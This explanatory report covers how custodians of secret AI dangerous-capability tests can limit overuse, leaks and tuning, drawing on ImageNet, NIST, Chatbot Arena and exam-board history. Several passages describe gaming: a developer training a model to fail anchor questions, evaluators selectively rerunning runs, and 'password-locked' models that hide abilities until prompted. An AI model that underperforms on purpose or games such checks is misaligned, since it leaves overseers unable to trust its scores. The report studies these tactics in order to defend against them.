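ImageNet's annual image-recognition contest allowed two submissions a week to its test server. ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from the Chinese internet company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015. The limit would have allowed about 48 in that time. The team made more than 40 submissions in five days in March.

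The organisers explained that such a team could pick the best of many similar models and use the test data to choose what to work on next. They asked Baidu to stay out of the contest for 12 months, and AIwire (2015) reported that the company fired the team's leader.

The team's leader, Ren Wu, had argued that the team was within the rules. Wu read "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week" as a limit on each person, not each team, a defence quoted in dswalter's *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*. With five authors, that reading would have allowed about 240 submissions over the whole period, but only ten in the week when the team made more than 40. A custodian should word the limit to cover the whole organisation and check who is submitting.

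The breach would have mattered more on a small test. For 200 models fixed in advance, the error bound is 0.7 points on ImageNet's 100,000 test images and 11.8 points on the VCT.

Kaggle also relies mainly on capping how often teams submit, usually with a daily limit. Blum and Hardt examined a contest in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, about nine each, and the public scores came from 3,600 examples. The leading submissions did slightly worse on the public examples than on the private ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. But a daily limit allows a large total if the test stays open. At five submissions a day, a team could make about 450 in three months, enough for a voting attack to score about 83% on 322 yes/no questions.

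NIST, the US government's standards and measurement agency, makes developers wait much longer. Most of its face-recognition tests allow one submission every four months (*Face Technology Evaluations*, 2016, updated 2025). Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* that the wait is meant to limit how fast developers can tune to the test data and to save computing. Participants must also sign an agreement and use an organisation's email address, which would make it harder to repeat Baidu's use of 30 accounts.

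In NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality*, the four-month wait between submissions starts from the last successful one, so a crash does not use up a developer's turn. After a crash, NIST sends the developer whatever diagnostic information it has and asks for a repaired version. Before a full evaluation, NIST runs the software on separate validation images to check that it gives the same output as on the developer's computers. These images need not resemble the real test images, so they reveal little about the test.

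NIST can keep doing this for years because developers send it their software and the test images stay with the agency. A developer whose software tries to contact a server can lose all its tests and published reports. When an AI model runs on the developer's computers, every run exposes the questions, so a waiting period only slows the exposure.

Another NIST test, *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), limited rounds of feedback. NIST accepted one algorithm per developer in spring, sent out report cards, and then accepted up to two more by September, so developers could learn from the test only once before their final entries. Blum and Hardt cite a method from Dwork and colleagues whose error grows in proportion to √(r · log k / n), where r is the number of rounds, k the number of queries and n the number of questions. With this method, a large batch of submissions adds much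 less error than the same number made one at a time. Plain scores do not have this guarantee, because a voting attacker can submit all the random answer sheets in a single batch.

### Limits for each developer or model family

A limit for each developer prevents one company from using up a shared test. On Chatbot Arena, which had no such limit, *The Leaderboard Illusion* found 27 private variants from Meta on the main ranking in the month before Llama 4's release, or 43 including a separate vision ranking. It found none from academic labs.

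The paper also reports its own trial of private testing, in which two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The margins of error were about 20 points or more, so luck could easily explain the gap between the identical copies. A company that could publish only the better score would still benefit from that luck. The paper is less clear about how large the benefit becomes with many variants. Its simulation shows a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, but it also gives a figure of about 100 points for only 10.

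Extra variants also gave companies more of the users' prompts. The team's share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three. A custodian who counted only published scores would miss this exposure.

Chatbot Arena replied that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, so a company cannot simply report its highest score. But it can still use the private scores to decide which model to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to, for example, three variants at a time. NIST's *IREX 10*, an iris-recognition test, already lists every submission alongside each developer's best. On a dangerous-capability test, a full list would also expose a developer who kept submitting versions until one scored low enough.

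Limits for each model family are harder to apply, because the developer decides what to call a new model. They can also block a necessary retest. UK AISI first tested a version of Claude Mythos Preview that could not complete its simulated industrial control system. McFadyen and colleagues report that a newer version became the first to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. A limit of one test per family would have left only the weaker result on record.

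### Lifetime limits and charges for disagreement

A lifetime limit on each question counts its use by everyone who takes the test. This is the most direct protection against leaks, since a leak at one developer can spoil the questions for all. The limit is hard to set because nobody has published how often testing leaks questions. If every question reaches its limit at once, the custodian has to replace the whole test and can no longer compare new models with older ones. The custodian can avoid this by staggering the replacements.

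A custodian could instead count a check against the budget only when the scores on the secret questions and the development set differ by more than a set tolerance, as Thresholdout does. With 200 development questions and 250 secret ones, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of 4.7 points. At a tolerance of 4 points, an honest developer's first check would count against the budget about 40% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take a tolerance of about 9 points, wide enough to hide a good deal of tuning. Every check also shows the secret questions to the model, whether or not it counts against the budget.

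For a secret test of a model that runs on the developer's computers, it is probably best to combine a lifetime limit on each question with a yearly limit on the results each developer receives.

### The danger of testing too little

The main objection to these limits is that an evaluator with only one try may mistake a broken setup for a weak model. The prompt might cut off the instructions, or the software might lose track of what the agent has already done. The score would then be falsely low, which is more dangerous than a falsely high score. OpenAI calls avoidable failures to draw out a model's ability "a measurement failure".

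The token limit alone can make a large difference to how well a model performs. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, the gain OpenAI cites, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no special skill. With 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps of the corporate network attack, so a 59% gain would be almost six more steps.

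UK AISI and the security company Irregular found something similar on shorter tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The paper warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a danger threshold.

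Extra tokens do not always help. McFadyen and colleagues compared typical published limits with much higher ones and averaged the gains across six models:

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical limit | Higher limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
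| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 tokens | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) also found that one model gained almost nothing from a much larger limit on Cybench, a set of cyber tasks. The model often used all its tokens without making progress.

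These results are a strong argument against short runs, but not against a query budget, because an evaluator can raise the token limit to 100 million and still report one result. The extra cost is mostly for computing. UK AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average, so five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000.

The harder conflict is over prompts, tools and software, because an evaluator may need several tries to get them right. A limit that forced the evaluator to accept the first attempt would use fewer test questions but make the score meaningless.

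### Debugging on a development set

The usual approach is to settle the setup on a development set and freeze it before using the secret questions. For dangerous-capability tests, this approach goes back to guidelines that METR published in March 2024. The evaluator runs the model on the development tasks, fixes the main causes of failure and repeats the process before moving on to the test set.

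METR distinguishes failures by whether they have an easy, general fix. It calls a refusal, a crash or a cut-off instruction "spurious" because it doesn't reflect the model's underlying ability. The evaluator should fix all of these failures, even those that first appear on the test set. If a model reasons badly about a difficult technical idea, the evaluator should try to improve its reasoning on the development tasks but must accept any such failures that remain on the test set.

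A development set works well for finding faults in a test made up of many separate questions. If the custodian assigns questions to the development set at random, a fault that affects 1.5% of all questions has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 200 development questions. A rarer fault could easily go unseen, but it would lower the score by less than 1.5 percentage points. The evaluator still has to recognise the fault. METR makes this easier by requiring someone to read every unsuccessful run.

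Debugging on separate development tasks works less well for long agent tasks, because there are so few of them. A set of ten development tasks would miss a fault that affects a tenth of all tasks about 35% of the time. UK AISI's simulated corporate network is a single task with 32 steps. An evaluator could build a second network for debugging, but it might not reveal the same faults.

The evaluator also cannot debug on just any public benchmark. HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam both ask questions that models answer without tools. Yet someone who used HealthBench to choose a token limit would have concluded that long runs don't help, and that limit would have lowered the score on Humanity's Last Exam by about 12 points.

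With suitable development questions, the evaluator can check whether the token limit is high enough. McFadyen and colleagues subtract the score at half the limit from the score at the full limit, then divide by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3) to get the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat a gain below 1 point as weak growth. If a model scored 50% with 25 million tokens and 52% with 50 million, the gain would be 6.6 points per tenfold increase, so the evaluator should raise the limit before using the secret questions. If that costs too much, OpenAI recommends describing the score as a lower bound.

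Allowing repairs during the test creates a loophole. If a model gets each question right half the time, rerunning every failure once would raise its score from 50% to 75%. An evaluator who wanted a low score could instead find excuses to rerun the successes. To guard against this, METR has a third party check the transcripts and treats a clear drop in the score after reruns as evidence of gaming. The custodian can also require that nobody outside the evaluator's team sees a score until the repairs are finished. The whole process then counts as one query, just as a developer keeps its turn at NIST after a crash.

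METR also suggests trying the procedure on a reference model, or on a "password-locked" model, which shows an ability only when the prompt contains a password. An evaluator who cannot find the hidden ability has reason to doubt a low score on a real model. Both checks can use the development set.

METR described its guidelines as "informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. The arithmetic supports the guidelines for question sets like the VCT, but for long cyber tasks the custodian should allow more retests and accept that the tasks will lose their value as tests sooner.

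### A budget for 600 questions

Suppose a custodian has 600 questions and randomly assigns 200 to a development set, 250 to regular use and 150 to a reserve. Four developers each make three major releases a year. The custodian could set these rules:

1. Developers and evaluators can use the development questions as often as they like, including on snapshots of a model during training.
2. Each major release gets one reported result on the regular questions, averaged over ten runs of a frozen setup.
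3. Each developer gets one spare result a year, for example to retest a model after someone finds a better prompt or tool.
4. The evaluator logs every scored run, and no developer can withdraw a result.
5. The reserve stays unused until regular questions need replacing or the custodian suspects a leak.

That allows 16 reported results a year, 12 for releases and four spares. A score of 50% on 250 questions has a 95% margin of error of 6.2 points. A more cautious bound, which assumes the models are fixed in advance, is 8.6 points for one result, 11.1 for 12 and 11.4 for 16. The four spares widen this bound by only 0.3 points, so a custodian who refused them would gain very little precision and run a higher risk of missing a dangerous ability.

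The custodian should account for the margin when setting the highest score at which it clears a model. Suppose a model is dangerous if it could answer at least half of all such questions. To keep the chance of wrongly clearing one such model below 5%, the custodian should clear it only if it gets 111 (44%) or fewer of the 250 questions right. To keep the chance of any such mistake across all 16 results below 5%, the custodian should lower the limit to 102 (41%). These limits don't account for a developer tuning its models to the test.

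With so few results, a developer would achieve little by tuning to the scores alone. If it used all four of its yearly results for a voting attack, with two models that differed as much as the pair in the earlier example, its score would rise by only about 2 points. Leaks are a larger worry than tuning. If each release had a 2% chance of leaking the questions, the chance of at least one leak would be 22% after a year and 52% after three. With a 0.5% chance per release, the figures would be 6% and 17%. Both rates are invented, but they show why the custodian should keep questions in use for longer when enclaves or enforceable rules against storing data protect them.

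The table compares ways of using the 400 secret questions. It leaves out retests, most of which are run on systems that have already received the questions.

| Plan | Questions behind each score | 95% margin at a score of 50% | Most releases that see one question | When replacements run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole regular set each year | 250, then 150 | 6.2 points, then 8.0 | 12 | End of year 2 |
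| Replace 50 questions each year | 250 | 6.2 points | 48 by the end of year 4 | End of year 4 |
| Give each developer its own 100 questions | 100 | 9.8 points | 3 a year | No reserve from the start |
| Use new questions for every release | 33 | 17 points | 1 | End of year 1 |

New questions for every release would give the best protection against reuse, but the resulting 17-point margin is too wide for most decisions. Giving each developer its own questions stops a leak at one company from helping another, but a developer's logs could still contaminate its own next model, which is probably more likely.

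The reserve would do little to settle a close result. Adding all 150 of its questions to one developer's test would narrow the margin of error only from 6.2 points to 4.9 and leave the custodian with no unseen questions. The reserve is more useful for investigating a suspected leak, although the gap between scores on the regular and reserve questions would have to be about 10 points to be statistically significant.

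These plans can last only if people keep writing questions. If the custodian replaced a third of the regular set each year, every question would eventually serve for three years, or 36 releases. The reserve would cover the first replacement of about 83 questions and most of the second, so new questions would have to be ready by the start of the third year. At the rate virologists produced the VCT, writing 83 questions a year would take about 18 specialists each year. Replacing all 250 questions every year would take about 53.

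## How examination boards limit exposure of their questions

Examination boards have spent decades trying to keep expensive secret questions usable for longer. They can't write a new exam for every candidate, and anyone who has seen a question can pass it on. Some of their methods would also work for tests of AI models, but others depend on candidates forgetting most of what they see.

### Why adaptive exams overuse their best questions

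A computerised adaptive exam chooses each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. A right answer usually leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one, so candidates spend little time on questions far from their level. In simulations of the US military's entrance test, 15 adaptive arithmetic questions gave slightly more consistent scores than 30 questions on paper, according to *CAT-ASVAB Item Pool Development and Evaluation*.

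The software needs to know each question's difficulty, b, and its discrimination, a, which is how sharply the question separates people just below that level from people just above it. Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues (2026), in *S2A3*, a paper on the Duolingo English Test, use a standard model in which a candidate of ability θ answers correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The question's information, meaning how much the answer helps to pin down θ, is

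I = a² · P(1 − P)

A question's information is highest when the candidate has an even chance of answering it correctly. At that point, a question with a discrimination of 2 has an information of 1, while a question with a discrimination of 1 has 0.25. Software that always picks the most informative question will give the first one to every candidate at that level and may never use the second.

The military test starts every candidate at the same ability estimate, so without controls everyone would get the same first question and one of only two second questions. An early remedy was to pick the first question at random from the best five, the second from the best four, and so on. This made the order harder to predict, but candidates still saw the best questions far too often.

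Barrada, Mazuela and Olea point out in *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing* that a board that uses its questions unevenly wastes the money it spent on those no candidate sees, and that candidates can share the ones it gives to everyone.

### The Sympson-Hetter method

In 1985, Sympson and Hetter proposed a way to cap how often candidates see each question. Their method gives each question a probability K of being shown when the software selects it. If the question isn't shown, the software sets it aside for that candidate and tries the next best one.

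The board finds the values of K by simulation before the real exam:

1. Choose r, the largest share of candidates who should see any one question.
2. Set every K to 1.
3. Simulate the exam for a large group of invented candidates with a realistic spread of abilities. The military test used 1,900.
4. For each question, work out P(S), the share of candidates for whom the software selected it, whether or not it then showed the question.
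5. If P(S) is greater than r, set K = r / P(S). Otherwise set K to 1.
6. If the exam has n questions, make sure that at least n questions in the pool have a K of 1, so that no candidate runs out.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the highest exposure rate stops falling.

The formula works because a question's exposure is P(S) multiplied by K, which equals r. The board has to repeat the simulation because each candidate who is not given one question gets another instead, and this may push the replacement over the limit.

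Suppose an exam asks each candidate one question from a pool of four, with an exposure limit of 25% per question. Every candidate starts at the same assumed ability, so the software always ranks the questions in the order A, B, C, D.

| Round | A shown to | B shown to | C shown to | D shown to | Change after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | K for A becomes 0.25 / 1 = 0.25 |
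| 2 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0% | K for B becomes 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% | K for C becomes 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | None |

The military test followed a similar pattern. On its paragraph comprehension section, with a limit of one-third, the highest exposure rate fell from 100% in the first round to 54% in the second and 36% in the fourth, then stayed close to that. The scores lost only a little precision. The board chose one-third to match the paper test, which had six forms (versions of the exam). The computerised test had two forms, each given to half the candidates, so a one-third limit on each form meant that at most about a sixth of all candidates would see any one question.

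No method can reduce exposure below the length of the exam divided by the size of the pool. A 15-question exam needs a pool of at least 75 questions to meet a 20% limit, and at least 1,500 to meet a 1% limit.

The method has some gaps. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) notes that it may not do much to increase the use of neglected questions. Sharpnack and colleagues deal with this by having the software draw questions at random, with probabilities proportional to

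w · I^β

Here w is a weight for each question that serves the same purpose as K. If β is 0 and the weights are equal, every question is equally likely to be chosen, while if β is very large, the most informative question is almost always chosen. In 100,000 simulated sessions with a 1% limit, the most exposed questions appeared in 1.09% to 1.24% of sessions. Sharpnack and colleagues say a limit of about 20% is common for high-stakes exams.

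A question can also stay within an overall exposure limit while being used heavily among candidates of similar ability. If the strongest fifth of candidates all see a question and nobody else does, its overall exposure is only 20%. The Duolingo simulations therefore also tracked exposure within each ability level, which stayed below 6% against a limit of 10%.

This gap would be a serious problem for tests of dangerous capabilities. The leading models have similar abilities, so an adaptive test would keep giving them the same hard questions, which are the ones a custodian most needs to keep secret.

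### Kaplan and the computerised GRE

In November 1993, Educational Testing Service (ETS) introduced an adaptive version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many US graduate schools require, and offered it almost every day. ETS used a single pool of questions for this version from its launch until the start of October 1994, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland recounted in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd* (1997). Yet in May 1994, ETS told a New York State Senate committee that the exam was secure because it used many pools at once.

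The test-preparation company Kaplan sent 22 employees to take the exam in the second half of 1994. Eighteen of them took it between 28 October and early December, after ETS switched to a second pool of questions. Kaplan combined what its employees remembered into a list of about 200 questions and gave it to ETS on 10 December. *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reports Kaplan's claim that it collected 70% to 80% of the questions by simply telling staff to remember what they could.

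If both figures are right, the pool had about 250 to 290 questions, slightly fewer than the VCT. Eighteen people who each remembered 20 random questions from it would have been enough to produce the list. ETS's president allegedly replied that the questions were old, so Kaplan sent two more employees, who saw the same questions.

ETS suspended the computerised exam for the last week of December, then offered it for three weeks in January 1995 and for two or three weeks a month from February to August. It began rotating its question pools, wrote new ones faster, and studied how easily people could memorise questions and how much that would raise their scores. ETS also sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that Kaplan settled in January 1998 for $150,000 and agreed not to memorise and reproduce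 ETS questions again.

These changes did not stop people sharing questions. In the 2001–02 academic year, candidates in China, South Korea and Taiwan posted memorised questions online, according to The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002). The exam still reused questions and ran six days a week. CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters* reports that ETS compared score changes in 40 countries and found a significant rise only in those three places and Hong Kong. ETS suspended the computerised exam in all four.

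### ScoreTop and the GMAT

The website ScoreTop charged $30 a month for "VIP" access to questions from the Graduate Management Admission Test (GMAT), an adaptive exam for business schools. Some of the questions came from users who had just taken the exam. One user reported seeing 10 to 12 questions word for word, according to HeraldNet's *Business school test maker seeks Web cheaters*.

In June 2008, a federal court ordered the site's operators to pay about $2.3 million to the Graduate Management Admission Council (GMAC), which owns the exam. GMAC shut down the site, seized a hard drive with users' payment details and investigated 6,000 scores from 2004 to 2007. *Graduate Management Admission Council Completes Investigation of GMAT Test Takers Who Used* (2008) reports that GMAC cancelled the scores of 84 people. Twelve had posted live questions, and GMAC barred them from the exam for at least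 three years. The other 72 had written on the site that they recognised its questions in their exams, and GMAC let them retake the exam.

GMAC probably identified most of these people only because they had admitted it in writing. A developer that trained a model on logged questions would probably not say so on a public forum.

The damage may have been small. GMAC later concluded that the site's collections contained very few live questions and that most users gained little or nothing. GMAC had an interest in saying this, since it had to defend its exam and discourage people from paying for questions.

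GMAC responded mainly by punishing cheats. Its current rules treat collecting exam questions as a serious violation, with a ban from future exams and the possible loss of earlier scores. Exam companies said they had already begun using much larger question pools after the Kaplan episode, according to *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability* by FairTest, a group that campaigns against misuse of standardised tests.

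### Anchor questions and unscored trials

When a board replaces one form of an exam with another, it has to check whether the new form is harder. It can do this with anchor questions, which appear in both forms. Suppose last year's candidates got 60% on the anchors and 62% on Form A, and this year's candidates get 65% on the anchors and 60% on Form B. This year's candidates seem to be 5 points stronger, so they would probably have scored about 67% on Form A. The board concludes that Form B is 7 points harder and adds 7 points to each Form B score.

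Anchor questions have to stay secret longer than the others, and a leak among them affects every score. If this year's candidates did better on the anchors only because those questions had leaked, Form B was only 2 points harder, and the board has given everyone 5 points too many. On a dangerous-capability test, a developer could cause the opposite error by training its model to fail the anchors. The custodian would conclude that the new questions were easier than they are and lower the model's score.

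Unlike an examination board, the custodian of an AI test can give the old and new forms to exactly the same candidate. It can keep several open-weight models on its own computers, run them on both forms, and compare the scores. The models don't learn from the first form before taking the second, and no developer sees either. The custodian should use several models because a question that is hard for one may be easy for another.

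Boards also need to try out new questions before counting them toward scores. The military test includes one unscored trial question in each adaptive section. It comes second, third or fourth, so that candidates can't tell which it is and will make a normal effort on it.

Sharpnack and colleagues say that measuring a question's difficulty this way usually takes hundreds of responses, and that separate pilot exams are slow, costly and a security risk. They propose counting new questions immediately but giving them less weight while their difficulty is uncertain.

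AI tests have far fewer candidates. With 12 major releases a year, as in the example budget, it would take more than 15 years to collect 200 responses to a question. Running one model many times would show only how hard the question is for that model. A custodian could still use a few models on its own computers to find questions that are broken or far too easy, but fully adaptive testing looks impractical for now.

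### Limits on retakes

A candidate who repeatedly retakes an exam can collect a large part of its question pool. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Ass'n of Am. Med. Colls. v. Mikaelian* summarises a 1983 case in which the owner of a test-preparation company had taken the Medical College Admission Test (MCAT) eight times. The case concerned 879 questions in the company's practice materials. Up to half of the MCAT's questions appeared in more than one version of the exam.

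The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors take in several parts called Steps, has both waiting periods and a lifetime limit. According to the USMLE program, a candidate can take each Step no more than three times in 12 months. The fourth and final attempt must come at least 12 months after the first and six months after the third. The limit used to be six attempts, and the program says it lowered it partly to protect the integrity of the exam and partly to match the limits of most state medical boards. Unfinished attempts count, so a candidate who reads the questions and leaves early still uses one up.

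Candidates who pass a Step normally can't take it again. Doctors have no good reason to retake an exam they have passed, but this would be a bad rule for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a model "passes" by scoring low and may need a retest with a better setup. Counting unfinished attempts would also work poorly, because an AI test can crash for innocent reasons.

### New York's truth-in-testing law

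Unlike the previous methods, which keep questions secret for as long as possible, New York's 1979 law on standardised tests requires exam companies to file their scored questions and answers with the state within 30 days of releasing the results. Candidates can get copies of the questions along with their own answers, and the filed documents become public records. The law, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Disclosure of test contents*, covers only questions used to calculate the score, so unscored trial and anchor questions can stay secret.

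Supporters of New York's disclosure law argued that candidates could challenge faulty questions and learn from their mistakes. The exam companies objected that they could never reuse a disclosed version of a test. Walsh (1990), in *Test-Makers File Challenge to N.Y. Disclosure Law*, reports the College Board's estimate that replacing one version of the SAT, its college-admissions exam, cost more than $300,000. The board offered the SAT four times a year in New York and six times elsewhere, and blamed the difference on the law. A spokesman for the New York Public Interest Research Group replied that the companies had cut back to punish the state for protecting consumers.

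In *College Entrance Examination Board v. Pataki* (1995), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York temporarily ordered the College Board to disclose up to four SAT forms a year but let it keep any others secret. The judge wanted to preserve public scrutiny without making it impossible for testing companies to supply reliable exams.

New York's current law works in much the same way. The College Board must disclose four SAT forms in a year with seven or more regular test dates in the state, and three in a year with four to six. The MCAT's sponsor must disclose only one form every four years.

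The law also covered computerised exams. Companies had until September 1996 to file the whole pool of questions they were using on 1 December 1994. For the GRE, that was presumably the pool that Kaplan's employees had memorised.

Publishing the harmless questions from a secret AI test once they are retired would follow the same principle. Requiring disclosure after every result would be much more damaging, because the custodian would need new questions each time.

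### Where the comparison with exams fails

Exam security depends heavily on people's limited memory. Kaplan needed a group of employees and several weeks to collect its list, but a developer's server can record every question in a single run. According to Elon University, John Katzman of The Princeton Review suggested in 1994 that adaptive exams draw from 10,000 questions that the companies had already disclosed. A student could not memorise and share that many, but a language model could train on all of them very quickly.

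Exposure limits therefore protect an AI test much less than an examination. Suppose a custodian has 250 questions in use and shows each new model a random 50, an exposure rate of 20%. If four developers each release three models a year, each developer will have received about 49% of the questions by the end of the year, and about 93% will have reached at least one developer. Each score would also have a 95% margin of error of 14 points, compared with 6 points if every model answered all 250. An examination board can reasonably count how many people have seen a question, but for an AI test the number of organisations that could have recorded it matters more.

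It can also be much easier to prevent leaks from a model than from a person. Running a test does not change a model's weights, so if the custodian controls the computer and deletes the records, the model retains nothing from the test. The custodian can therefore run every question as often as necessary on an open-weight model, or on a proprietary one in a secure enclave.

Exam candidates are also mostly strangers, and one who remembers a question usually has no further use for it after passing. But a developer returns a few months later with a related model, and can use what it learned from the first test to prepare the new model. In the example above, each developer would account for a quarter of all the models tested in a year. GMAC cancelled the scores of 84 people, a number equal to only 1.4% of the number of scores it investigated.

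The small number of models also makes cheating harder to detect. ETS could spot an unusual rise in four places by comparing them with dozens of other countries. A custodian with 12 results a year has no such comparison group, and a sudden jump might mean that a developer had built a better model. The custodian also has to look for suspiciously low scores, which examination boards rarely worry about.

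Finding enough specialists to write and check new questions is probably a bigger obstacle than money. The GRE had about 420,000 candidates in 1994, so $300,000 would come to about 71 cents each. Over 12 model releases, it would come to $25,000 each, which a large AI developer could easily afford. But ETS's president said of the GRE, "We don't have an infinite supply of questions", even though that exam needed only general verbal, mathematical and reasoning skills. Far fewer people could write a question about altering a dangerous virus, and the custodian has to be able to trust everyone who writes one with the answer.

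## Sealed tests that are opened once

A custodian can avoid most of the problems of reuse by using each question only once. In a sealed test, the custodian fixes a set of questions in advance, opens it for one scored run and never uses it as a secret test again. A developer cannot tune a model to results that don't exist yet, and if the questions leak through the developer's logs, they leak too late to help the model being tested. Physicists and doctors have used sealed envelopes for similar reasons, with mixed success.

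### A hidden clock at Fermilab

The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, measured how fast muons (heavy relatives of the electron) wobble in a magnetic field. An earlier experiment had disagreed with theory by 2.4 parts per million, so the analysts knew which answers would be exciting. To keep that knowledge from influencing them, two Fermilab scientists outside the experiment set its clock to a secret frequency in March 2018, according to Fermilab's *Why is the Muon g-2 Experiment Shifting Time?*

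The clock's normal rate is 40 million ticks per second. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives the secret rate for the last three years of data as between 39.997 and 39.999 million. Every result was therefore wrong by an unknown 25 to 75 parts per million, at least ten times the disagreement with theory, so an analyst who wanted a particular answer could not tell which way to adjust the analysis.

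Fermilab locked the clock for its Muon g-2 experiment away from the experiment's members, and independent scientists checked it every week, according to *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020). Gizmodo reports that the two people who knew the clock's rate, Joe Lykken and Greg Bock, each had a sealed envelope with the figures from the first run, and that Lykken kept both envelopes in his office.

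Five teams analysed the final data separately. Software added a different secret offset to each team's answer, so the answers could not drift towards one another. After reviewers had checked each analysis, the teams switched to a shared secret offset and compared results. For the first run, members of the experiment removed the last offsets only after their final decision to publish, according to *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021). In July 2023, members met in Liverpool to open two envelopes for the next batch of data. Wright reports in *Mismatch with Standard-Model Predictions Reaches 5 Sigma* that the new result agreed with the old one and was twice as precise.

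The seal worked well because the analysts could finish nearly all their work without the secret, and the people who knew it took no part in the analysis. It protected against unintentional bias but not against fraud. *Blinding for precision scattering experiments* (2023) describes a similar scheme for another muon experiment and says that defending against a malicious insider with large computing resources is very impractical. A custodian of a dangerous-capability test may have to plan for fraud by a developer with a lot of money at stake.

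### LIGO's false signal

LIGO, a US observatory that searches for gravitational waves (ripples in spacetime), tested its own scientists during its 2009–10 observing run with the European detector Virgo. A few members were allowed to add fake signals without telling anyone whether they had done so. They could move the detectors' mirrors to mimic a passing wave (*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, 2011). The details of any fake signals went into an envelope that was to stay closed until the search was complete.

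A strong signal that arrived on 16 September 2010 was fake, but the scientists didn't learn this until they opened the envelope on 14 March 2011, with 300 people in the room. By then, LIGO recounts, they had calculated that noise alone would produce something like it once in 7,000 years. They had also written a paper announcing the first direct detection of gravitational waves, had an independent committee check it, and voted unanimously that it was ready.

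The exercise was still useful. According to a LIGO (2017) talk, the possibility of a fake gave all the scientists a reason to doubt whatever they already believed, and the collaboration agreed on its standards of evidence for the first time.

Opening the envelope also revealed a mistake by the injection team that nobody could have discovered earlier. The analysts thought they had seen two black holes merging in the direction of the constellation Canis Major. The injection team had meant to imitate a neutron star and a black hole merging in a different part of the sky, but two bugs in its old software produced a signal that didn't match the team's description.

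Evans writes in *Following GW150914 Through the DARM Signal Chain* that LIGO's blind injections were "only blind by convention", because any member willing to break the rules could find evidence of them in the detector's records.

Those records later proved valuable, because a secret test with missing paperwork can mislead people almost two decades later. *GW070605* (Fong, Cannon and colleagues, 2026) searched LIGO's old data with modern software and found what looked like two neutron stars merging in June 2007. Noise would produce such a strong signal less than once in a billion years. Neither the public list of fake signals nor LIGO's internal one included it, but the record of commands sent to one of the mirrors showed that someone had injected it.

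### How doctors read sealed envelopes

In a randomised clinical trial, chance decides which treatment each patient gets. A doctor who knows the next assignment can hold back a frail patient until the old treatment comes up, which makes the new treatment look better than it is. Many trials have therefore put the assignments in numbered, sealed envelopes and told doctors to open each one only after enrolling a patient.

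Schulz asked doctors at more than 20 workshops whether they had ever worked out trial assignments in advance or seen someone else do it (*Subverting Randomization in Controlled Trials*, 1995). More than half the participants at each workshop described at least one case. Some people had opened unsealed envelopes, felt their weight or held them up to a light bulb. A few had used an intensely bright lamp in the radiology department for opaque envelopes. One doctor was searching the lead investigator's files for the assignment list when a colleague walked in and helped him look.

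Kennedy, Torgerson and colleagues (2017), in *Subversion of allocation concealment in a randomised controlled trial*, measured the damage in one hernia surgery trial that switched from envelopes to a central telephone line halfway through. The new operation probably needed a longer anaesthetic, so surgeons had a reason to spare older patients from it. With envelopes, one surgeon's patients had a median age of 33 in the new-treatment group and 69 in the other. After the switch, the figures were 63 and 65. Records of envelope numbers also showed that some envelopes had been skipped. The trial's investigators left out the results of three clinicians.

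Schulz and colleagues recall in an article for the James Lind Library that, across 250 trials, those with inadequate concealment reported treatment effects 41% larger on average. Later studies found a bias in the same direction, but its size varied.

Schulz recommends lining envelopes with foil and, before opening each one, writing the patient's name on the outside so that carbon paper inside copies it onto the assignment. That leaves evidence if someone opens an envelope early. Schulz also says that whoever prepares the assignments should not choose the patients, treat them or judge the results. The telephone line worked better than envelopes mainly because the people who wanted to know the assignments no longer held them.

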